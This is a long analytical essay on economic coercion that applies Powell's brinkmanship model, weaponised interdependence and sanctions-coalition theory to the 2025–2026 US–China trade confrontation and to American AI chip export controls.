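Schelling worked out how states with nuclear weapons can put pressure on each other. Two states that can each destroy the other, even after absorbing a first strike, can't credibly threaten a nuclear attack, because the attacker would be destroyed too. But either can take steps, such as starting a limited war, that raise the risk of an accident or misjudgement leading to a nuclear war nobody chose. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Brinkmanship means pressing an opponent by raising a shared risk that neither side fully controls. Powell (2003) models it as a game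 in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*.

The states in Powell's model dislike every increase in the risk and accept it only because conceding looks worse. He cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of the Cuban missile crisis, which found that leading officials thought a nuclear war could start without either side deciding to start one. They accepted some of that risk and used it to influence Soviet choices.

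### Critical risk

A state's critical risk is the highest chance of disaster it will accept before it prefers to concede. Powell calls the same quantity resolve. A state that holds out at a risk r, and wins unless disaster strikes, expects (1 − r) × win + r × disaster. Setting that equal to what it gets by conceding gives

critical risk = (win − concede) / (win − disaster).

| | Sender | Target |
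|---|---|---|
| Win | 100 | 0 |
| Concede | −10 | −60 |
| Disaster | −400 | −400 |
| Critical risk | 110 / 500 = 0.22 | 60 / 400 = 0.15 |

If both sides know these figures, the target concedes at the start and there is no crisis. The target knows that the sender would let the risk rise past 15 percent, so holding out would only expose it to danger.

This sender's threat of ordinary sanctions was empty, but a 5 percent risk of rupture lowers its expected payoff by only 25, which is 5 percent of the difference between its payoffs from winning and from disaster. Brinkmanship can therefore help a sender that has a lot at stake but would lose too much by imposing ordinary sanctions.

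The sender loses this advantage once the target has broken the agreement. In the finished-project example, complying cost the target 110, which raises its critical risk to 110/400, or about 0.28, so the target would outlast the sender.

### When neither side knows the other's figure

Governments can only guess at each other's critical risk. Powell compares the contest to an auction in which the bids are risks. The state willing to run the higher risk wins, but both states run the risk at which the loser quits. A state that knew it would be outbid would not bid at all, so crises happen only when each side thinks it may be more resolute.

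Suppose each side thinks the other might be soft, meaning that it would quit when the risk reached 5 percent. The target could hold out to that point and concede if the sender had not quit. By the figures above, this is better than conceding immediately if the target thinks the sender is at least 30 percent likely to be soft. The same strategy is better for the sender if it thinks the target is at least 19 percent likely to be soft. Both sides can easily hold these beliefs at the same time. If neither is soft, they run a 5 percent risk of losing 400 each in a dispute they would have settled at no risk had they known each other's numbers.

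Uncertainty also makes states stop short of their critical risk. In one of Powell's examples, each side thinks it equally likely that the other's critical risk is above or below 10 percent. A state whose own critical risk is 10 percent then lets the risk rise only to about 1.5 percent, because it can't be sure of winning by holding out longer. As one side comes to look tougher, the risk rises until the two sides look evenly matched, then falls because the other side learns that it is probably the weaker.

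The size of the two economies enters the formula only through what each side would lose in a rupture. A small state that cares a great deal about an issue can outlast a large one that cares little.

### Dependence that restrains and dependence used as a weapon

An older school of thought holds that trade between states makes coercion less useful. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, its best-known proponents, argue that global networks make states depend on each other and that unequal ties tend to even out over time. Nye applies the idea to cyberattacks, which states are less likely to launch if the damage would spread back to them.

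Farrell and Newman (2019) reply that many networks become more lopsided as they grow. Firms converge on a few hubs, such as a payment system or a dominant supplier, because hubs are cheap to use and everyone else already uses them. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). Farrell and Newman call using hubs against others in this way weaponised interdependence.

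To use a hub for coercion, a government needs authority over it and domestic laws and agencies that let it use that authority. Farrell and Newman compare international bank messaging with the internet. The United States and its allies could both monitor bank messaging and cut states off from it, as long as they agreed. On the internet, Washington could collect information alone but lacked the domestic institutions to demand another state's exclusion. Their theory also doesn't cover goods that many suppliers sell. Drezner's definition, in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, limits the advantage to a "contained system", so it doesn't hold over a target that can find a way around the hub.

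The two views correspond to different changes in the running example:

| Change | Sender's critical risk | Target's critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| A rupture would cost both sides 800 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| A rupture would cost the target only 250 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

In the second row, deeper dependence restrains both governments but doesn't change which one can hold out longer. In the third row, the target can now hold out longer because it controls something the sender needs or has found substitutes for what the sender sells.

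The kind of goods traded matters as well as the amount. Economists call two-way trade in similar products, such as cars for cars, intra-industry trade. Among threats to restrict trade from 1962 to 2005 in the TIES data, targets that depended more on the sender's trade were more likely to give in, but only if the two countries sold each other different things. With no intra-industry trade, the estimated chance that a target conceded fully rose from under 10 percent for the least dependent targets to about 80 percent for the most dependent. Where most of the trade was in similar goods, the chance stayed low even for the most dependent targets, probably because each country could itself make most of what it bought from the other and losing the trade would hurt both about equally. The mix of goods had no clear effect on how often senders made threats.

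The United States and China mostly trade different goods. China buys soybeans, aircraft engines and advanced chips, and sells the magnets that American factories need. Each should therefore be able to hurt the other more by cutting off trade than, say, the United States and Germany could by refusing each other's cars. According to the International Energy Agency, China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 but refined 91 percent, so its chokepoint is mainly in refining.

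### The confrontation of 2025

The United States and China tested these ideas in 2025, when each raised the other's costs in turn. Reuters' *Timeline of US Trade War with China* (2025) records the moves by date:

| 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| February to early March | Tariff of 10%, then 20%, to press China over fentanyl | Tariffs on American fuel and farm goods, export curbs on five metals |
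| 2–11 April | New tariff of 34%, then 84%, then 125%, which makes 145% in all | Matches each rate and restricts exports of seven rare earths |
| 12 May, Geneva | Cuts its rate to 30% for 90 days | Cuts its rate to 10% and promises to lift its other measures |
| Late May to June, London | Stops some exports and threatens student visas, then agrees a framework | Starts granting licences to some magnet producers |
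| August | Lets Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China, extends the truce | Extends the truce |
| 9–10 October | Announces a further 100% tariff and controls on critical software | Adds five more rare earths to its controls, announces port fees |
| 30 October, Busan | Cuts the fentanyl tariff to 10%, suspends its port fees | Suspends the October controls, resumes soybean purchases |

Neither side gave way in the first ten days of April. On 11 April, China matched the American rate and signalled that it would ignore any further "numbers game with tariffs". Stopping there made sense because rates above 100 percent already make most trade unprofitable, so another increase would add little to the threat. Washington could infer that tariffs alone would not make Beijing concede.

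At Geneva, the United States and China each cut their tariffs on the other by 115 percentage points. The United States kept the higher tariff, but it had started the escalation to win concessions and left with little more than an agreement to talk. Beijing could infer that Washington would not keep a 145 percent tariff for long, but China's own cut gave Washington reason to think that Beijing wanted relief too.

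Within three weeks, Trump accused China of breaking the deal, which covered mineral exports, and China denied it. China's licensing system was more effective than tariffs because it let officials slow the supply of magnets without announcing a new sanction each time. The clearest retreat by either side came in August, when Washington reversed its April ban on sales of the H20, an advanced AI chip, as part of the talks over rare earths. Beijing could infer that the United States would trade away a control it had justified on security grounds, although Nvidia also wanted the sales and the administration may have had other reasons.

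That inference may explain why China went further on 9 October, when it widened its mineral controls and tightened scrutiny of semiconductor users. Trump responded the next day that there was no longer any reason to meet Xi Jinping, but he did not cancel the meeting, and within three days his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it was on track. The two leaders settled on 30 October, two days before the new American tariff was due to start. Both sides retreated from their October threats and made further concessions. The United States cut an older tariff, and China agreed to buy soybeans and act against fentanyl. A week later China suspended its October measures, but not the rare earth licensing it had introduced in April.

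An observer would find it hard to tell from the announcements alone which government was more resolute. Each backed down as part of a deal, so each could describe its concessions as a trade for something it wanted.

### The courts and the truces of 2026

American courts had put the tariffs in doubt before the second round began, which gave Beijing a reason to wait. On 28 May 2025, the US Court of International Trade ordered the emergency tariffs removed, though the order was stayed during the appeal, according to the World Economic Forum's *US-China Trade Policy Timeline 2025*. An appeals court also ruled against the administration, by seven votes to four, according to Beasley (2026) in *The End Of Liberation Day*.

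On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts objected that the government's reading of the law would leave the president "free to issue a dizzying array of modifications at will" (quoted in Tuccille 2026, *The Supreme Court Didn't Fully End the Trade War*). Trump had used that power to raise tariffs from 34 to 125 percent in a week.

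Customs officers stopped collecting the tariffs on 24 February. The same day, a 10 percent tariff on imports took effect under a different law, which allows at most 15 percent (Mondaq's *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects IEEPA Tariffs*). The new tariff was to last 150 days, and by late July the administration had turned to several other legal routes (Kurtzleben 2026, *Trump administration employs new legal paths for tariffs after Supreme Court defeat*).

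The ruling probably made American tariff threats slower and smaller, but it may also have made the remaining ones easier to believe. A president can still raise tariffs after a formal investigation, such as one under Section 301, and the target can watch the procedure advance, as in the disputes Drezner studied. A tariff that takes months to prepare is also more awkward to drop after a phone call.

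The truce survived the ruling. On 23 September 2026, Bessent announced that the two governments would extend it from 10 November to 10 January 2027. He said that China was keeping its soybean pledge but falling short on other farm goods (ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026)). Washington had considered an extension of three to six months, and Beijing had wanted longer. Wu Xinbo, a Fudan University scholar and former adviser to the Chinese foreign ministry, was not worried about the short extension because he was confident that the United States couldn't end its dependence on Chinese rare earths in two months (Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року*).

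China confirmed the terms on 9 November. It suspended a 24 percent tariff but kept one of 10 percent, and Washington again held back its Section 301 measures against Chinese shipping (The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026)). Neither side had changed its position much, but Washington kept the truce while still complaining about rare earth supplies. Beijing could take this to mean that slow deliveries would not bring the tariffs back.

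On 15 November, the Commerce Department issued its rule against Chinese companies using advanced American chips in other countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Four days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen without announcing a settlement of the chip dispute, and neither side withdrew its latest move. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Beijing needed to stop American export controls from escalating but should avoid reimposing its own controls on rare earths, because that would end the truce (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Other analysts thought China had gained most from the year's three summits, because it kept the talks going and gave up little (Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*).

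These readings are compatible. Washington could infer from November that it can tighten chip controls without immediately losing the truce, and Beijing could infer the same about holding back minerals. Neither has learned how much risk of a total rupture the other would accept, because the two never came close to one after Geneva.

### Whether economic escalation can get out of control

Powell sets two conditions for applying his model outside the Cold War. There must be an outcome that both sides consider worse than giving in, and the steps they take against each other must raise the chance of that outcome without either side choosing it. A total rupture between the United States and China probably meets the first condition in most disputes, but the second is much more doubtful.

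Scholars dispute the theory of brinkmanship even for nuclear weapons. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5* notes that the theory assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war, and critics object that in most nuclear crises a person still decides whether to escalate. Trade has no equivalent of a false radar warning that leaves minutes to respond. A government imposes a tariff by order, usually with a starting date, and can remove it the same way. China's 125 percent tariff rate lasted about a month. The United States and China suspended their October 2025 threats within a month of making them.

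If every step can be reversed, the risk of rupture rises slowly. Suppose each month of confrontation carries a 1 percent chance that trade collapses for good. The target in the running example would then hold out as long as it was sure that the sender would give way within about sixteen months, when the total risk would reach about 15 percent. In theory, brinkmanship can still work at this pace. Powell cites work by Barry Nalebuff showing that states in a slower crisis hold out longer and run the same total risk. But in a trade war both sides lose money every month, and those losses would probably decide who quit well before the risk reached 15 percent. The confrontation would then be a contest of endurance, and the sender would again have to ask whether it can afford its sanctions.

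There are three ways in which governments might still lose control.

**Politics at home** can force leaders into an escalation they did not plan. The chip rule of November 2026 followed the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. It came days before a summit at which Trump played the allegations down, and according to The Straits Times, officials in Beijing blamed divisions within his administration for the new curbs. Analysts also expect the new Congress to press for stricter chip controls from January. A president who wants to avoid escalation may be unable to, and an opponent can see that. Institutions the president does not control can also undo an escalation, as when the courts removed the tariffs.

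Companies don't return to their old suppliers just because a government lifts an order. A carmaker that has redesigned its motors to avoid Chinese magnets has no reason to change them back. In November 2026, a year after the truce, rare earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war, although that may be because Beijing was holding them back. This damage builds up gradually, so it frightens a target less than a sudden disaster would.

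A military crisis would be the most dangerous outcome. Economic pressure might make a government more willing to use force over Taiwan. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig estimate that Ukraine's decoupling from Russia made war more likely, which is a reason to take this risk seriously. In a military crisis, the disaster would be a war, and the economic threat would depend on the same uncertain mechanism as a nuclear threat.

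An AI coalition could try to create the missing element of chance by design. Suppose trade with a violator continued only if ten parties all voted each year to renew it, and each had a 2 percent chance of refusing for reasons of its own. Trade would then lapse in about 18 percent of years, which is above the target's critical risk of 0.15 and below the sender's 0.22. The target would give way if it expected a lapse to last. But the parties could restore trade the day after an unwanted lapse, and the target would know that, so it would expect to lose a few days' trade instead of 400 days' worth. To make the threat work, the coalition would have to make a lapse very hard to undo, and its members would then face the same 18 percent chance of disaster. If the target had already finished its project, its critical risk would be 0.28, so it would hold out anyway.

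## Narrow technology sanctions

A sender that can't credibly threaten to end all trade with a major power can instead threaten to withhold a few goods that the target can neither make nor buy elsewhere. Most trade would continue, so the sender would lose little and the target would have more reason to believe the threat.

This argument has three premises: the measure costs the sender little, it costs the target a lot, and the sender can enforce it. These conditions tend to be hard to meet together. A good that buyers badly need is usually profitable to sell, so banning its export hurts the sender's own companies. A ban also raises the price that the target's companies will pay, which makes evasion more profitable.

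### A smaller threat in the running example

In the running example, broad sanctions cost the sender 40, which made its threat empty. Suppose that a narrow measure costs the sender 25 and the target 50. If the target refuses, the sender expects to gain 0.2 × 100 + 10 = 30 from imposing the measure, more than the 25 it costs, so the threat is credible. But complying would cost the target 60, more than the 50 it would lose to the sanctions, so it would refuse even if it were certain that the sender would impose them.

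| Measure | Sender's cost | Target's loss | Is the threat genuine? | Chance of sanctions needed to make the target comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 40 | 100 | No, since 30 < 40 | Above 0.6 |
| Narrow | 25 | 50 | Yes, since 30 > 25 | No chance is high enough |
| Narrow, on goods the target can't replace | 25 | 100 | Yes, since 30 > 25 | Above 0.6 |

The ordinary narrow measure may not be credible. The 0.2 chance of compliance was for broad sanctions, and a target that prefers the sanctions to complying will normally endure them. If the chance falls below 0.15, the sender is better off backing down. A measure can therefore be so mild that the target doesn't believe the sender will impose it, unless the sender has some other reason to do so.

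Mild measures can still win smaller concessions. If the senders asked a producer only to declare a data centre, and doing so meant a loss of 40, it would comply if it thought the chance of sanctions was above 0.8.

Advocates of narrow sanctions have in mind the last row of the table, where the outcome depends heavily on enforcement. If 40 percent of the banned goods still reach the target and its loss shrinks in proportion, the loss falls to 60 and the target has no reason to comply.

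### The record of targeted sanctions

Narrow technology sanctions are related to the targeted or "smart" sanctions that the UN and the United States turned to after the suffering in Iraq in the 1990s. Smart sanctions, such as asset freezes, travel bans and arms embargoes, aim to hurt a regime's leaders and their supporters while sparing everyone else. In *Sanctions Sometimes Smart*, Drezner (2011) reviewed the research and found moderate support for the view that they are more humane than full embargoes, but also found that they were no better at winning concessions and in many ways worse.

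Arms embargoes are the closest parallel to a chip ban. Michael Brzoska, whom Drezner cites, found that embargoes had become better at keeping weapons from fighters but changed the target's behaviour less than 8 percent of the time. Even so, the governments that imposed them had grown more satisfied with them. Drezner's political explanation is that targeted sanctions show a government is doing something, attract little criticism and barely interrupt trade, so the government can keep them in place indefinitely.

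Financial measures worked better when the demand was small and the target had no substitute. The US Treasury got several countries to change their money-laundering rules because foreign banks needed access to American markets. When Washington tried to use access to its capital markets to force larger changes on Sudan, Russia and China, the targeted companies and agencies found other financing at little cost.

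The comparison with full embargoes probably makes targeted sanctions look less effective than they are. The UN's embargoes on Iraq, Haiti and the former Yugoslavia all won at least moderate concessions, but military force accompanied all three. Governments may also choose measures that cost them little in disputes they don't expect to win. Drezner called his assessment preliminary.

Chip controls also differ from an asset freeze because they hurt an industry instead of the private fortunes of a few officials. But one of Drezner's warnings applies to both. A measure that puts pressure on a government in only one way fails if the government can block that pressure, whereas a costlier measure gives the government several reasons to yield.

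### American chip controls since 2022

The largest current attempt to withhold a narrow technology is the American effort to keep advanced AI chips from China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes them as expanding "in fits and starts".

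| Date | What Washington did | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences, which it would normally refuse, for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | To limit the computing power China could use for military and civilian AI |
| October 2023 | Lowered the limits to cover the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had slowed down for Chinese buyers | To close a workaround |
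| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, with licences for chip exports worldwide and for some model weights | To stop chips reaching China through other countries |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China | The chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers |
| May 2025 | Stopped short of enforcing the Diffusion Rule | Industry and allied governments had protested |
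| July–August 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | Talks over rare earths, and a wish to keep Chinese developers on American technology |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allowed H200 sales case by case | To strengthen the American technology industry |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries, and rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule | To stop companies getting around the existing controls |

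Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to comply with the 2023 limits, but in April the administration began requiring a licence to sell it to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. The administration relented in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that selling China weaker chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American products. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold few.

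President Trump announced the H200 decision after meeting Xi Jinping. The H200 was much more powerful than the H20, although it was two generations behind Nvidia's best chips by late 2026. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales* (2026), the January rule barred exports that reduced the supply available to American customers or exceeded half of what those customers received. It also required testing by an independent laboratory in the United States and a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the country. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the sales as good for American technology.

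This time Beijing restricted imports of the chips. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China later let ByteDance and Tencent bring in a limited number but required them to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

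The new rule took effect two days later. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give China-based companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for American companies.

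### What the controls cost American companies

The best measurements of how export controls on Chinese customers affected their American suppliers come from *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and their co-authors. The controls led to a broad separation of American and Chinese supply chains, but the economists found no sign that American companies moved supply chains home or to friendly countries. The affected suppliers lost $130 billion in market value, and their profitability, employment and bank borrowing fell. In the revised study, Crosignani and colleagues conclude that the controls impose significant costs on the companies that make the technology the policy is supposed to protect.

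A fall in share prices reflects what investors expect a company to lose over many years. If shares trade at about 20 times annual profits, $130 billion corresponds to roughly $6.5 billion a year in lost profits. The study also covers controls on many technologies and on particular Chinese firms. Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls*, a summary by some of the study's authors, counts affected suppliers as far back as 2016. The $130 billion figure is therefore a poor estimate of what the AI chip rules alone have cost.

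Diversified investors bear some of the loss too. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* that mutual funds holding the affected suppliers' shares had lower and more volatile returns.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, while Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it would not affect total revenue at all. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports both. Kress had a reason to reassure investors, but her argument makes sense, because Nvidia has a backlog of orders and can sell other customers the chips it can't sell to data centres serving Chinese companies.

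The sender's cost therefore depends on how scarce chips are when the ban begins. While demand exceeds supply, a ban mostly changes who gets the chips. If supply caught up, Nvidia would lose the sales, and the cost of 25 in the running example could rise back towards 40.

These estimates also leave out retaliation, which can be broad even when the sender's measure is narrow. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to lapse in the same month as the new rule, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

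### What the controls have done in China

The controls have made it harder for Chinese companies to get computing power, but they have left large gaps. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that has argued against selling China advanced chips, estimated in October 2026 that Chinese companies got 24 percent of their AI computing power by renting chips in other countries. It put the share from smuggled Nvidia chips at 22 percent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. Nobody can measure smuggling precisely, but if the estimates are close, nearly half of China's AI computing power came through channels the controls had not blocked.

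The rented half of that was legal until November 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba have reportedly trained models in overseas data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia. Chris Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, puts the share of computing power from renting at about a fifth and says it could have reached a third in 2027 as new data centres opened. (He is the author of *Chip War*, and a different person from the Miller who studies nuclear proliferation.)

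Closing that channel seems to have hurt Chinese AI developers within weeks. According to press reports, Zhipu had planned to release its next model in November and may now have to wait until 2027, and Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal to lease computing capacity in Indonesia. These are only two companies, and AI developers miss release dates for many reasons, but the reports suggest that Chinese companies could not immediately replace the chips they had been renting.

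The controls have also helped Chinese chipmakers. James reports that domestic chips had taken over much of the Chinese market by the time the H200s arrived. Beijing's own import limits contributed to this, and it had wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, so the controls were not the only cause. But each year that Chinese buyers switch to Huawei leaves them with less to lose from a later American threat.

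### Why companies evade and governments let them

*When are Sanctions Effective?* (Navin Bapat and Bo Ram Kwon, 2015) examines the enforcement of sanctions. Under strict rules, companies in the sanctioning country lose sales to foreign rivals, so they are tempted to evade the rules and their government is tempted to enforce them loosely.

Suppose a company can earn 10 by filling a forbidden order, but loses that 10 and pays a fine of 40 if inspectors catch it. The company does better by evading the rule as long as the chance of getting caught is below 10/(10 + 40), or 20 percent. If a foreign rival would win the customer for good whenever the company refuses the order or gets caught, the company would also lose 10 in later profits, and the threshold rises to 20/(20 + 40), or 33 percent. Foreign competition therefore forces the government to inspect more, although each time it succeeds in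 enforcing the rule, the rival gains another customer.

The more of a target's market a central AI producer's companies supply, the more harm the producer can do by cutting the target off, but the more its companies lose if it enforces the ban. A target that sees this may expect leaky sanctions, which Morgan and Kobayashi gave as one reason targets hold out.

The American government has shown some of this reluctance. Before the H200 decision, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for months that keeping American chipmakers out of China helped their Chinese competitors. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. The New York Times found that the department had approved dozens of Chinese companies with ties to firms under trade restrictions.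 One of them, New Matrix, gave an address in an empty building, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*.

While chips are scarce, Nvidia loses little by obeying the sanctions, but a middleman with mostly Chinese customers has few other buyers. An investigation by CBS News and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a research group, found that RiCloud AI, one of Nvidia's preferred partners, belonged to a Chinese company and had agreed to lease 300 servers with advanced chips to what CBS called a small whisky importer in Taiwan.

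A larger penalty can make up for weak inspection. If getting caught cost the company in the example 200 instead of 40, evasion would be profitable only if the chance of detection were below 9 percent. Some distributors seem to have made a similar calculation after the November rule. They reportedly told customers they would not sell chips to anyone who rented any computing power to Chinese businesses, although the rule allows small amounts. Losing access to Nvidia's chips would cost a distributor much more than the profit on one sale.

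Whether the controls tighten depends on how long the government keeps up its efforts. Washington is sending additional export-control officers to its embassies to look for smuggled chips, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. But the new restrictions could increase smuggling, since Chinese companies that can no longer rent chips will pay more to buy them.

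### Whether a control can also be a threat

The November rule is a strategic embargo in Pape's sense, not coercion, unless Washington offers to lift it in return for something. According to the press release (BIS, 2026), the rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from getting around existing restrictions. The release doesn't mention anything China could do to have them lifted. Around the time of the November summit, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Relief would then depend on the age of the chip, so Beijing would have no reason to change its conduct.

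The same rule does threaten the companies that run data centres. Those already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence or stop by February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports. The threat is clear, and it is believable because cutting off one operator in Malaysia would cost the United States almost nothing. The operators have no other source of Nvidia chips and would lose some customers by complying, which is close to the last row of the table.

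It would be harder to use the controls this way against China. A sender that benefits from denial has to give up that benefit when it lifts the ban. If denying the target advanced chips were worth 30 to the sender, it would exchange that for compliance worth 100, as long as it could restore the ban if the target broke the rules again. If denial were worth 120, the sender would do better to keep the ban, and a target that knew this would ignore any promise of relief. Officials who describe chips as decisive for national security are in effect telling Beijing that they place a high value on denial.

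The H20 reversal during the rare earth talks suggests a lower one. But neither the H20 nor the H200 decision rewarded China for accepting a limit on AI. Beijing could reasonably conclude that using its hold over minerals is a better way to get the controls relaxed than accepting limits on AI.

As sanctions relief under an AI agreement, the United States could license the rental of computing power to Chinese companies for as long as inspectors certified that China was complying. Miller notes that some analysts saw rented computing power as a possible source of leverage, because China might come to depend on it. If a dispute began, a data centre in Malaysia could cut off a Chinese customer the same day, whereas chips that Chinese companies had already bought would stay in China.

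This has drawbacks for both sides. After the rental ended, a Chinese company would keep any model it had trained on the rented chips, so the relief would give away some of the capability the controls were meant to deny. China would also have to accept dependence on rented chips, and its limits on H200 imports suggest it would rather use weaker chips of its own.

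## Sharing and compensating the costs of a sanctions coalition

A narrow measure makes a threat easier to believe because it costs the senders less. A coalition can also change who bears the cost. The running example has so far treated the sender as a single government, but in a real coalition some members would lose far more than others. A target that hopes to escape sanctions will watch the member with the most to lose, as Moscow could watch Germany hesitate over a gas pipeline before the 2022 invasion.

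### The most exposed member

Suppose six governments threaten a central AI producer. Each has the same stake (100), chance of success (0.2) and loss from backing down (10) as the sender in the running example, so each will accept a cost of up to 30. Sanctions would cost five of them only 10 each. The sixth sells the target a component that nobody else makes, and would lose 40. The target loses 100 if all six take part and 50 if the sixth stays out.

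The sixth government will back down, since 30 is less than 40. The target would then lose 50 by refusing and 60 by complying, so it refuses even if it is sure that the other five will go ahead. The threat is therefore only as credible as the commitment of the most exposed member the coalition needs.

Now suppose the other five each promise the sixth 3 if it imposes the sanctions.

| | Without compensation | With compensation |
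|---|---|---|
| Exposed member's cost | 40 | 25 |
| Cost to each of the other five | 10 | 13 |
| Total cost to the coalition | 90 | 90 |
| Does the exposed member carry out the threat? | No, since 30 < 40 | Yes, since 30 > 25 |
| Target's loss | 50 | 100 |

The threat is now credible and sufficient, because a compliant target gives in once it believes the chance of sanctions is above 0.6. If it does, nobody pays anything.

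Compensation redistributes the cost of sanctions among the coalition's members but does not reduce the total. Together, the six governments will accept a cost of at most 180. If the exposed member lost 140, the total would be 190, and no division of it would keep all six in the coalition.

### Leaving the cost to others

The other five face a different temptation, which is to free-ride. Suppose the coalition could lose any one of them and still hurt the target enough. A government that quietly dropped out would save the 10 that sanctions cost it and still benefit if the target complied. Backing down might cost it only 4, because the coalition as a whole had kept its word. It would then expect 0.2 × 100 − 4 = 16 from dropping out, compared with 10 from taking part, or 7 if it is also paying compensation. It might also win some of the trade that the others gave up. If several members try this,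 the coalition collapses.

The exposed member can't free-ride, because the sanctions fail without it, but it can bargain over compensation. It needs a little over 10 to take part, while the others would pay up to 100 between them to keep the coalition together, so it has good reason to exaggerate its losses.

### Martin on leaders and institutions

Martin (1993) argues in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* that coalitions usually overcome free-riding because one government, the leading sender, organises the sanctions and wins over the rest. It links their cooperation to something else they care about, through side payments or threats. These offers and threats must also be credible. Martin argues that a leader gains credibility by choosing measures that are costly to itself and by working through an international institution, since both raise the audience costs it would face if it broke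 its word.

She tested the argument on 99 cases of sanctions since 1945 and found that costly measures coincided with high levels of cooperation.

A sanctions coalition can fail when partners doubt its leader, as in 1982, when the United States tried to make its NATO allies join sanctions on the Soviet Union. The Reagan administration threatened them with what amounted to a trade war. Martin notes that American firms were lobbying Congress to soften the sanctions and that legislators introduced bills to end them, so Congress was unlikely to support an escalation. The allies held out, and Washington lifted the measures in November.

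The correlation between cost and cooperation is weaker evidence than the theory needs. Governments may accept costly sanctions, and join each other in imposing them, simply because they all think the dispute is serious. Martin also acknowledges that sanctions without a leader may never be organised, in which case they would be missing from any dataset. Her estimates of how many countries join are so uncertain that the range always includes just one country.

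### Whether coalitions help at all

Drezner found in his book that sanctions do not need wide support, though policymakers mostly assume they do. He looked for the reason in a later article, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner 2000), which used 110 cases from the data of Hufbauer and colleagues. Nobody cooperated with the main sender in 61 of them, and cooperation was significant in only ten.

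The target lost about 1 percent of national product when the main sender acted alone and 3.6 percent when other countries cooperated significantly. But without the backing of an international organisation, more cooperation was associated with significantly smaller concessions.

Drezner considered two bargaining explanations. Senders might look for partners mainly when targets are most stubborn, or a coalition united around a principle might be unable to compromise. He found little support for either. The evidence pointed instead to backsliding, his term for governments agreeing to join and later changing their minds. A target that expects backsliding has reason to wait rather than concede.

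His main example is the American grain embargo of 1980, imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Eight days after President Carter announced it, the other big exporters pledged not to take advantage of it. Within days Moscow offered Argentina 25 percent above the market price, and Argentina abandoned the pledge. Australia and then Canada increased their sales. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year, and President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

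Backing from an international organisation reversed the pattern. Drezner thinks such organisations keep members cooperating by passing on side payments, reassuring each government that the others are keeping to the sanctions, and giving leaders an excuse to resist lobbies at home. He doubts that threats to punish defectors can do the same, because once a member has left, the others no longer want to bear the cost of a second set of sanctions.

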